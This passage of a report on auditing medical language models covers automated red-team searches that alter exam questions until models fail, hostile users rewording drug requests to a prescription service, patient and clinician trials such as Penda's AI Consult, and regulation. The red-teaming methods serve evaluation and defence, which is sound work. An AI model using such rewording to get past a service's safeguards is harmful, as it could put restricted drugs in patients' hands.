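or 10.8% of the claims, from 600 checks instead of 10,000. Both samples must be random. The number of missed inventions is the least certain part, and eight in 400 is compatible with anything from about 90 to 340 of them. If the clinicians had looked only at flagged claims, they would have corrected the false alarms and never learned about the inventions that the judge had missed.

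## Automated search for failures in medical models

In the audits described so far, people chose the changes to the test cases in advance. A program can also write test cases as it goes, checking each answer and changing the question if the answer is right. This automates red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025) describes a manual version, in which 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals tested models with real-world cases and six medically trained reviewers re-examined the answers.

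In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) automated the search for failures with a framework called DAS (Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic). The paper's final version appeared in *Nature Health* on 15 July 2026. They tested 15 models from 2024 and the first half of 2025 in four areas.

| Area | Test cases | Headline result |
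|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Exam questions the model had answered correctly | 94% failed |
| Privacy | 81 requests that would breach privacy rules if fulfilled | 86% leaked private information |
| Bias | 415 questions chosen or written to bring out bias | 81% of answers changed |
| Hallucination | 131 prompts that had made older GPT models hallucinate | 74% contained errors |

In the last three areas, the researchers picked cases on which they expected models to fail, so the percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use. The 81% figure for bias covers only tests that added a sentence such as a senior doctor's opinion. When the program instead changed the patient's identity, language or emotional tone, about 24% of answers changed.

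### Five attempts at one question

*Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2025 preprint by Pan, Jian and colleagues, tested robustness using MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. For each model, the researchers took 100 questions it had answered correctly, and OpenAI's o3 then chose from six ways to alter them. The last column gives the researchers' own ratings of how plausible each change is in practice.

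| Change | Example | Right answer | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the right option | "None of the options are correct" replaces the eye drops the patient needs | changes | low |
| Invert the question | Which treatments are *not* the best? | changes | low |
| Add options | Eight or nine choices instead of four or five | stays | low |
| Add an irrelevant story | A relative's or a pet's illness | stays | medium |
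| Add a misleading opinion | Most colleagues favour a wrong answer | stays | high |
| Enter an impossible value | Creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is 420 mg/dL instead of 4.2 | changes | high |

If the model answered correctly, o3 tried another change or a combination of changes, always starting from the original question. It stopped at the first wrong answer or after five rounds. An answer counted as wrong if it didn't match the answer key of the altered question.

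One of the preprint's examples is a question about why a man could catch gonorrhoea twice. Claude Sonnet 4 had answered it correctly, and the search continued as follows:

| Round | Change | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right option removed | correct |
| 2 | Irrelevant story | correct |
| 3 | Options added | correct |
| 4 | Options added, right option removed | correct |
| 5 | Irrelevant story, question inverted | wrong |

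In the last round, the question mentioned a cousin's puppy that needed vaccinations and asked which explanations were *not* the best. Claude named three of the four. The framework counts this question as a failure, although Claude got four of the five altered versions right and most of the fifth.

### What the 94% measures

Because the search stops at the first failure, its result measures how often it finds a failure within five attempts, not how often a patient would encounter one. The chance of finding at least one failure grows with the number of attempts, even if the model's reliability stays the same. If the attempts are independent and each has a 10% chance of producing a failure, the search finds one 41% of the time within five attempts and $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$ of the time within ten. A result of 94% after five independent attempts would correspond to about 43% per attempt.

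The real rate per attempt can't be worked out this way, because the attempts are not independent. The program learns from earlier answers, and the model fails more easily on some questions than others. Suppose the model fails on 10% of questions whenever the program alters them and never fails on the rest. One attempt would then find failures in 10% of questions, and so would ten. The researchers also tested each change separately, which is more informative. The most effective change, inverting the question, caused failures in 60% of cases on average, so a large part of the 94% comes from being able to switch methods and try again.

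The 94% is also a median across models, not a share of all the answers. (A figure caption calls it a mean, but the averages of 86.7% for proprietary models and 98% for open-source ones imply a mean of about 92%.) OpenAI's o4-mini did best, failing on 69% of questions. Three repeats of the whole search on o3 gave an average failure rate of 77.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the result is repeatable. But every repeat includes the retries, so repeating the search doesn't remove their effect.

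An auditor who wanted to estimate how often an application fails in use would draw real messages at random and submit each one once. A search is far more efficient for finding out what kinds of failure exist, and it costs only \$8 to \$12 per 100 questions. A search report should give the share of questions that failed after one attempt, after two, and so on. The preprint includes a graph of these shares, in which Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 often fail at the first attempt, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 usually take more attempts to fail.

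The search also needs a baseline failure rate, which an auditor could measure by submitting each unaltered question up to five times and stopping at the first wrong answer. If a model gets each question wrong in 2% of identical runs, the auditor will record a failure for almost 10% of questions without changing the text.

### Harder questions and flawed questions

Pan and colleagues first replaced the usual instruction that only one option is correct with "more than one option can be correct". This change alone lowered the scores of Llama 4 Scout, MedGemma and Gemma 3 by more than 35%. They had selected the 100 questions under the old instruction, so at least a third of these three models' previously correct answers probably became wrong before the search began.

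The new instruction can also make a wrong answer defensible. One question asks which signalling molecule in an asthma patient promotes antibody class switching, and the options include IL-4 and IL-13. Both do this. A model limited to one answer would choose IL-4, the textbook example, but a model that may choose several could reasonably pick both and fail. (The irrelevant story in this question was that a cousin's lucky number is 13.)

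Inverted questions are harder for anyone because an answer counts as wrong unless it lists every option in the key. Someone who judges each of five options correctly 90% of the time would get all five right only 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). The researchers report no results for physicians on the altered questions, so it is unclear how much of the models' failure rate comes from the extra difficulty.

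Two physicians checked whether the altered questions were valid. They accepted 97% of those with impossible values, 96% of the inverted ones and 86% of those with added options. These rates are for samples of altered questions, and flawed questions are probably more common among the failures. Suppose 14 of 100 questions with added options are flawed, and a model fails all 14 because the answer key is wrong or ambiguous. If it also fails 20% of the 86 valid ones, or about 17, then 14 of its 31 failures (45%) come from flawed questions. The search increases this share further, because it moves on when the model answers a valid question correctly and stops when the model fails a flawed one.

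Pan and colleagues suggest that high exam scores may reflect memorization. One of their examples supports this in a way they don't mention. The question is about a woman's nails and refers to a photograph that a text-only test can't show, yet GPT-4o answered the original version correctly, either by a good guess or from memory.

### One attempt at open-ended questions

A second robustness test avoids several of these problems. It used 192 cases from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of open-ended health questions with grading criteria written by physicians. For each case, o3 picked a criterion that the tested model had met, such as referring the patient to an emergency department. It then rewrote the message once to make the model violate that criterion, by adding an irrelevant story, a misleading opinion or an impossible value. Each of the six models failed in more than 70% of cases.

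This result is stronger evidence of a real weakness than the 94%, because retries can't explain it and the researchers rated the three changes as the most plausible. But it isn't a rate that patients would experience, because o3 knew which criterion it was trying to break. Some criteria may also have failed by chance, since the researchers don't report how often a model met the same criterion again when they resubmitted the original message.

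On the original cases, o3 had the best score (42%), but the six models' failure rates on the adversarially rewritten messages did not differ significantly (p = 0.43). A hospital could not use these failure rates to choose among the models.

### Which failures clinicians should count

*Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), from MCML, the Munich research centre to which several of the researchers belong, says that medical AI frequently fails "in realistic scenarios". But the researchers themselves rate only two of the six changes to exam questions as directly simulating something likely to happen in practice. They defend the less plausible ones as tests of whether a model understands the medicine. That is a reasonable purpose, but failing a logic puzzle is weak evidence that a model would give a patient bad advice. The problem extends beyond DAS. A 2026 scoping review of 33 robustness studies found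 that only a third clearly mimicked plausible clinical scenarios.

Rating each type of change isn't enough, because the program may carry out a plausible type of change badly. The misleading opinions are supposed to resemble a patient's mistaken belief or a colleague's suggestion, and the researchers rate them as highly plausible. But one question about a chemotherapy drug mentions "a patient with similar symptoms diagnosed with Inhibition of thymidine synthesis". That is how a drug works, not a diagnosis, and no doctor would write it. The impossible creatinine value is a much more realistic error, since anyone can leave out a decimal point.

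Clinicians should therefore read the altered text of each failure. Two clinicians could first answer the altered question without seeing the key or the model's answer. If they disagree with the key, the auditor should discard the case. For the remaining cases, the clinicians would judge whether such a message could reach the application being audited and how much harm the wrong answer could do. A failure on an inverted exam question may not matter to a hospital that uses the model to sort messages, but a failure to notice a misplaced decimal point would matter to one that uses it to check doses.

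### Rare and hostile inputs

A rare input can cause many failures if enough people use the application. Suppose one record in 5,000 contains an impossible laboratory value, and the application overlooks 60% of these values. A random test of 300 records would probably contain none. But a hospital network that processes 100,000 records a month would have about 20, and the application would overlook about 12. An automated search can find this weakness, and the network can then use its own records to estimate how often such values occur.

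Average scores also hide rare failures. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues tested 11 models on 690 medical scenarios. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored 0 on at least one scenario. The researchers, who work for the medical AI vendor John Snow Labs, had a language model score the answers and had people check about 10% of them. The automated judge tended to be too generous when an answer sounded empathetic but left out a necessary safety step. An automated search using such a judge would miss some of the most dangerous failures.

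The success rate of a search is the right measure of the risk from hostile users. Someone who wants a drug they shouldn't have can keep rewording the request to an automated prescription service, such as the one in Utah, and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 65%, which describes the risk better than the 10%. The auditor should give the search about as many attempts as a real attacker could make, and also test whether the service blocks people who keep trying.

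### When a stable score is misleading

An answer that never changes can also be a sign of trouble, although a search looks for answers that change or become wrong. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) examined this in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, using AI-MASLD, a framework named after a fatty liver disease. In advanced cirrhosis, liver enzymes in the blood can fall to normal levels because few liver cells are left to leak them. The researchers argue that a model's stability score can likewise look good because the model has stopped responding to clinical content.

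They gave seven models six kinds of test, each with 40 pairs of a clean case and an altered one. Two measured how often a correct answer became wrong, one when the patient used everyday language and the other when the patient's account contradicted the medical findings. Three measured how well the model extracted clinical facts from text with redundant details, emotional language or a scrambled order of events. The sixth changed the patient's demographics. The table shows how many initially correct answers became wrong, as implied by the published rates, and the average extraction score on the altered cases.

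| Model | Flips, everyday language | Flips, contradictions | Extraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Int4 | 1 of 39 | 2 of 38 | 1.47 |
| DeepSeek | 2 of 39 | 2 of 34 | 4.79 |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 39 | 9 of 33 | 4.60 |
| Qwen3-8B, medically fine-tuned | 10 of 34 | 14 of 28 | 0.49 |

Qwen-Int4 is a compressed model, which stores its numbers less precisely so that it can run on cheaper hardware. It had the fewest flips overall, so an auditor who looked only at flips would have ranked it first, but it extracted facts poorly.

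The extraction score multiplies recall (the share of the important facts that the model found) by purity (the share of its extracted facts that were right), and divides by a penalty for length:

$$\mathrm{MI} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{purity}}{\log_{10}(\text{tokens} + 1)}$$

A 100-token answer can't score above 0.5 under this formula, so the published scores must include a scaling factor. Qwen-Int4 must have scored low because it missed facts or added wrong ones, since an answer would have to grow from 100 to about 10,000 tokens for the length penalty to halve the score.

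Shen and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that Qwen-Int4's judgments are "absent, not stable". The model judged 39 of the 40 clean cases correctly in one flip test and 38 of 40 in the other, and nearly all of those answers stayed correct. A model that ignored the content could do this only if almost every case in a test had the same right answer, such as "urgent". The researchers also measured flips and extraction on different cases, so Qwen-Int4 may have handled the flip cases well and the extraction cases badly. To settle the question, they could measure both on the same cases, then remove the decisive finding, such as vomiting blood, and check whether the model rates the case as less urgent.

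The study also does not show that compression caused the poor extraction, because it compares Qwen3-Max with Qwen-Int4, a compressed version of a different model, Qwen3-32B. The researchers also blame medical fine-tuning for making a smaller model less stable. In the contradiction test, the fine-tuned version flipped 14 of 28 answers and the original flipped 9 of 33, but a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

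### Pairing invariance tests with directional tests

The general warning is correct even if Qwen-Int4 did respond to the cases, because an application can pass any invariance test by always giving the same answer. A directional test detects such an application. Suppose an auditor tests three applications that sort patients' messages. Each receives 100 messages with harmless rewording and 100 with a new danger sign that should make the answer more urgent.

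| Application | Answer changes after harmless rewording | Answer becomes more urgent after a danger sign |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "same day" | 0% | 0% |
| Reacts to almost any change | 40% | 95% |
| Reacts mainly to clinical changes | 3% | 95% |

The first application has the best stability score but is useless. The second looks as good as the third on the directional test alone, so readers need both columns to see that the third is the best. The harmless changes and the danger signs should alter about the same amount of text, so that an application can't do well just by reacting more to longer additions.

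DAS includes both kinds of change, but its directional test for impossible values lacks a matching control. When the program enters an impossible value, it also adds the option "There is false/impossible information in the text" and tells the model to choose that option if it applies. A model could pass every time by choosing this option whenever it appears. Adding the same option and instruction to questions with normal values would show whether the model detects the error.

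## Trials with patients and clinicians using the model

An automated search, like any test of a model on its own, scores only the text the model produces. In real use, a patient decides what to tell the model, and a patient or clinician decides what to do with the answer. Researchers can measure those two steps only by giving the application to people.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having certain symptoms and decide what to do. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right level of care for each. The five levels ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants chose a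 level of care and named the conditions they had considered.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly relied on internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses, at most two per person. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times per scenario.

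| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one in conversation with a participant | Right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of up to about 48%.

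In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people who used online searches or their own judgment were better at naming conditions than people who used a language model. The trial found no significant difference in choosing the level of care, which matters more for safety. Bean and colleagues write in their web summary that people are better off using online searches or their own judgment, but the trial supports this only for naming conditions. The models were also mediocre at choosing the level of care by themselves, so the participants were not the only problem.

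### Where the conversations failed

On average, the three models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but in only 69% when a participant supplied the information. Participants named one in fewer than 35% of their final answers. An auditor who scored only the model's side of these conversations would have missed this second, larger drop, which happened after the model had already named a relevant condition.

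Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

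The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions in the participants' final answers, 39% were right, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

To see whether exam scores would have predicted these results, the researchers selected 236 MedQA questions that matched the conditions in the scenarios. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with people's results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the matching questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

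A language model then replaced the participants and played the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, much more often than real people. They also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

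If people's accuracy rose point for point with simulated patients' accuracy, a line relating the two across scenarios would have a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care and between −0.17 and −0.01 for conditions. Each line is based on only ten scenarios, so the slopes are imprecise, but their margins of error all exclude 1. Scripted patient replies would improve on single-message triage tests, but they probably have a similar weakness, because the auditor decides in advance what the patient will mention.

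The trial was also limited because its participants weren't ill and newer models have replaced all three that they used. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a test that gives more recent models vague or misleading complaints and checks whether they ask the key questions first and correct unsafe plans. This could show whether models have become better at getting information out of patients, but not whether patients would then follow the advice.

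### AI Consult in Nairobi

Clinicians may use a model's advice better than the public does. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship see most of the patients. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the visit notes to GPT-4o whenever the officer finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means the model flagged no problems, and a yellow bell marks advice the officer can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still makes every decision.

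*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the rollout in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the officers in each clinic. The abstract reports 39,849 visits, but the two groups total 39,579, with 20,589 visits to officers who had the tool and 18,990 to officers who didn't.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which officers had the tool or that the study was about AI. The table shows how often they found an error from March onwards. The error rates are calculated from the published relative reductions and numbers needed to treat.

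| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Random disagreement tends to shrink the measured difference, so the true effect on the notes may be larger.

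A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. The tool encouraged officers to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note had 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. If an officer asked about allergies but didn't write down the answer, the physicians could count that as an error. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where fuller notes help most, so some of the improvement was probably in the records rather than in the care.

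OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. All but one of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Blinding protects the ratings from this conflict of interest, but not the choice of what to analyse or emphasize. The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the visits, and its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Officers with the tool had revised their notes in response to problems GPT-4o flagged, so a related model would probably rate the revised notes favourably. Korom and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

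### The effect of the rollout

In February, officers with the tool ignored many of its warnings. Between 35% and 40% of their visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as for the comparison officers, for whom the tool ran in the background without showing its alerts. Penda found that the alerts often arrived too late to be useful, so it rewrote the software to deliver them in less than three seconds on average and adjusted what triggered them. In March it began coaching officers and telling each one how they compared with their colleagues.

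The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool in February and 13% lower afterwards. Korom and colleagues call the later effect significantly greater, but the published intervals imply a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference between the two. The drop in unresolved alerts is better evidence that the rollout made a difference. Because Penda changed the speed, the thresholds and the coaching within a few weeks, the study can't separate their effects.

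There was a cost in time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

In a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Only about 39% of patients answered the call. Patients' behaviour is also a doubtful guide to the quality of care. Those whose medicines the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% versus 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

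### A second trial, with patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of whether the tool benefits patients. The researchers, who included three of the first study's authors, all from Penda, randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial.

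The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and harm from a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher).

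The adjustment reverses the direction of the result, which is possible because patients from each clinic were unevenly split between the groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of the controls. The trial was sized to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

The trial had no prespecified safety margin and could not detect rare harms. These limitations appear in the discussion, which is more careful than the abstract's claim that the tool is safe.

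As in the first study, the notes were better with the tool. The odds that a note recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high. Several things may explain why this didn't clearly help patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, and better notes don't always mean better care. The control group may also have learned from the tool during the first study, which ended four days before the trial started. Officers with the tool in that study began to make fewer mistakes that triggered a red alert. If the new random assignment ignored the old one, about half of the control officers who had taken part in the first study had just spent 11 weeks with the tool.

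The tool may still have helped individual patients. In a report by Michigan Public (2026), a clinician says she would have sent one child home on any other day. She credits the tool with helping her, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Such cases show that the tool can catch errors, but they don't show how often it does.

### Silent running

Before clinicians use a model, a hospital can run it on live cases and hide its output from them. *The silent trial* (2022) describes such a test of a model that predicted kidney obstruction in infants, though it was not a language model. In development, its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen affected infant above an unaffected one, had been 0.90. On live cases it was 0.50, no better than chance. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed since development. After the researchers corrected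 for these changes, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

Silent running can reveal such changes in the data, as well as missing fields, slow responses and too many alerts, but not whether clinicians will follow bad advice or ignore good advice. It is also a poor test of a chatbot, because patients never see the chatbot's replies and so can't respond to them.

Hiding the output also raises an ethical problem. During the first Penda study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after seeing an officer who was not shown the tool's output, which included several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs. A hospital should decide beforehand whether someone will monitor the hidden alerts and when that person must step in. It will have to write these rules itself, since *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for such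 evaluations.

### Supervised pilots

In a supervised pilot, real patients use the application while someone who can stop it watches. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients at a Boston clinic chat with Google's AMIE before an urgent care appointment. A physician followed each chat live and was to interrupt if, for example, the patient was in danger or became very distressed. After the first ten patients, the researchers paused to review all the data.

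The physicians never had to stop a chat, but they stepped in three times to clarify or correct something, including once to rule out a possible emergency. A pilot like this can reveal common problems, including technical ones, and limit the harm they do, but it can't show that serious problems are rare. If one chat in 50 needed stopping, a pilot with 100 patients would still have a 13% chance of including none.

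The patients were also at lower risk than average, because the clinic had excluded anyone who needed emergency care and the study excluded mental health complaints. Halfway through, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the chats had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the pilot in effect tested two applications on about 50 patients each. The study had no comparison group without AMIE, so it can't show whether the chats improved care.

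### Randomized comparisons and wider use

A randomized comparison can show whether care improves, because it includes everything that people do with the output. The Penda trial randomized officers instead of patients, since an officer who has learned something from the tool can't forget it for the next patient. The results are therefore clustered by officer. The researchers planned for 9,000 patients and assumed a design effect of 1.5, so those patients would provide about as much information as 6,000 independent ones.

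Even a good trial can miss rare harms and problems that appear only in wider use. Yuksel (2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that expanded from a pilot with 28 physicians to 1,028 users. Voluntary feedback declined after the pilot, so a hospital that relies on complaints could wrongly take their absence as evidence that the assistant is safe. Hospitals need to keep checking a random sample of outputs.

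### Too much trust and too little

Clinicians can follow a model even when it is wrong, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six patients.

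Physicians who received only correct advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the flawed advice affected only the three patients it concerned, the loss on those patients was about 28 points. Errors would be rarer in practice. If one answer in 20 were wrong, the average score would fall by about 1.4 points, but the loss on the affected patients would be just as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

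Warnings may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The traffic light probably worked partly as a second opinion, and physicians could come to trust it too much as well. In the first Penda study, physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits where AI Consult's final rating of the treatment was green.

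Penda's officers more often relied on the tool too little. In the second trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Officers followed it fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officers' decisions unjustified in 716 cases. This trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may be another reason it found no clear benefit.

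An auditor should measure how often users accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Planting errors in live care would be dangerous, but clinicians can review past cases in which a few of the model's answers are known to be wrong. The same test would work wherever a physician checks a model's decisions, such as prescription renewals.

### Are trials too slow?

Models change within months, so a trial may be out of date by the time it is published. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026. The second Penda trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and was published in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability".

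Most of this delay came after data collection, which took less than eight weeks in the Oxford trial and about 12 in Nairobi. A hospital that runs its own trial doesn't have to wait for a journal to publish the results. It could turn a tool on for half its clinicians, look at the results after three months and repeat the comparison when the vendor makes a major change. For smaller changes, rerunning stored cases may be enough.

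Some findings also apply to newer models. A more accurate model won't help a patient who ignores its answer, or an officer whose alert arrives after the patient has left. But newer models may ask better questions or explain themselves more clearly, so old trials show which failures to test for in today's applications but can't prove that those failures still occur.

Without trials, hospitals would still adopt these models rather than wait for better evidence. ICT&Health's *AI in healthcare* (2026) reports a warning by the researchers Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg that adoption is already moving faster than evaluation.

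The objection is most convincing for rare outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues cite calculations that detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Enrolling that many at the trial's rate would take well over two years, and the model would probably change several times in that period. Epocrates, a medical reference service, suggests that future trials may need to measure steps in care instead of clinical events. Such trials would be faster, but they would have to check what clinicians actually did, because the Penda studies show that better notes are not enough.

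## What regulators and hospitals require before use

Regulators usually have to decide on an application before anyone has run a trial as large as the ones in Nairobi. The United States, the European Union and England all have rules that cover a model that reads a patient's symptoms and history and suggests "emergency", "same day" or "routine". None of them sets a minimum accuracy for such a model or prescribes a perturbation test.

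| | United States | European Union | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Performance testing and labelling if it is a regulated device | Risk management, technical documentation and a clinical evaluation | A hazard log and a clinical safety case, as well as device registration |
| Who judges it | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A notified body, except for the lowest-risk devices | Clinical safety officers at the manufacturer and the hospital |
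| Numerical threshold | None | None, but the AI Act will make developers set their own | None |
| Perturbation test | None, though FDA is considering some | None, though the AI Act will require robustness | None |

### When FDA treats the model as a device

American law counts software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device unless an exemption applies. Congress exempted some clinical decision support in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency reissued on 29 January, explains how it interprets the four conditions. To be exempt, the software must:

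1. not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings;
2. work from medical information such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines;
3. give recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment;
4. let the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

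A model that suggests urgency can easily fail the last two. A single answer such as "emergency" is a specific output, which fails the third condition. FDA says it won't enforce the device rules in that case if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Time-critical decisions fail the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the reasons. These are the likely outcomes for five versions of the application, based on FDA's own examples:

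| What the application does | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Gives a clinician a ranked list of next steps for non-urgent patients, with reasons | Not a device |
| Recommends one care pathway for a patient with chronic back pain | FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules |
| Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury | Device |
| Tells a clinician whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke centre | Device |
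| Advises patients directly | Device |

The model in the example has to recognize emergencies, so it is probably a device even if only nurses see its output. But the boundary is not sharp. At FDA's March briefing for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said that an acute-care setting doesn't by itself make software a device, and that software warning of harm within 24 hours doesn't always fail the fourth condition. Developers who are unsure can ask the agency for a determination.

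When asked about language models, the officials said that one may meet the fourth condition if it sufficiently enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations. This is harder for a language model than for a scoring formula because the model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. A nurse who reviews those reasons isn't necessarily reviewing the basis of the recommendation. The trial in Pakistan with physicians trained to use AI also suggests that clinicians accept wrong advice even when they have time to think.

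For exempt software, FDA recommends labelling that covers the intended users and patients, the required inputs, the data behind the algorithm and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the output flag missing or unexpected values. Developers may use other approaches. FDA notes that some may have to run usability tests to show that professionals can review the software's recommendations, but officials said they had no specific tests to suggest. Developers need no clearance before selling exempt software, so a hospital can buy an application that no regulator has examined.

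### What FDA asks for if it is a device

Most developers of moderate-risk devices use the 510(k) route, in which they show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New types of low- or moderate-risk device go through the De Novo process, and the highest-risk devices need premarket approval. FDA staff judge the evidence in all three. They can question a developer's test set or accuracy target, but there is no general pass mark for triage software.

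FDA's guidance on what to submit is incomplete. Its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes appendices on usability evaluation and an example model card (a short summary of a model's data, performance and limits). FDA put the final version on the lower-priority "B-list" of its guidance agenda for fiscal 2026. Sheppard Mullin's *Deregulation on the Menu* (2026) reports that FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026. Three weeks later, FDA reissued its decision-support guidance, which still lists the withdrawn document among the policies the agency intends to follow.

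There is little precedent for language models either. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. However, the consultancy Innolitics points to UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics says UpDoc has a conversational interface but follows a fixed protocol underneath. That makes it a poor guide to how FDA would treat a model that decides the urgency itself.

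### The tests FDA is considering

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that comes much closer to a reliability audit. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it in detail. The FDA's paper rates a function's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department for chest pain rates high, even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the rating.

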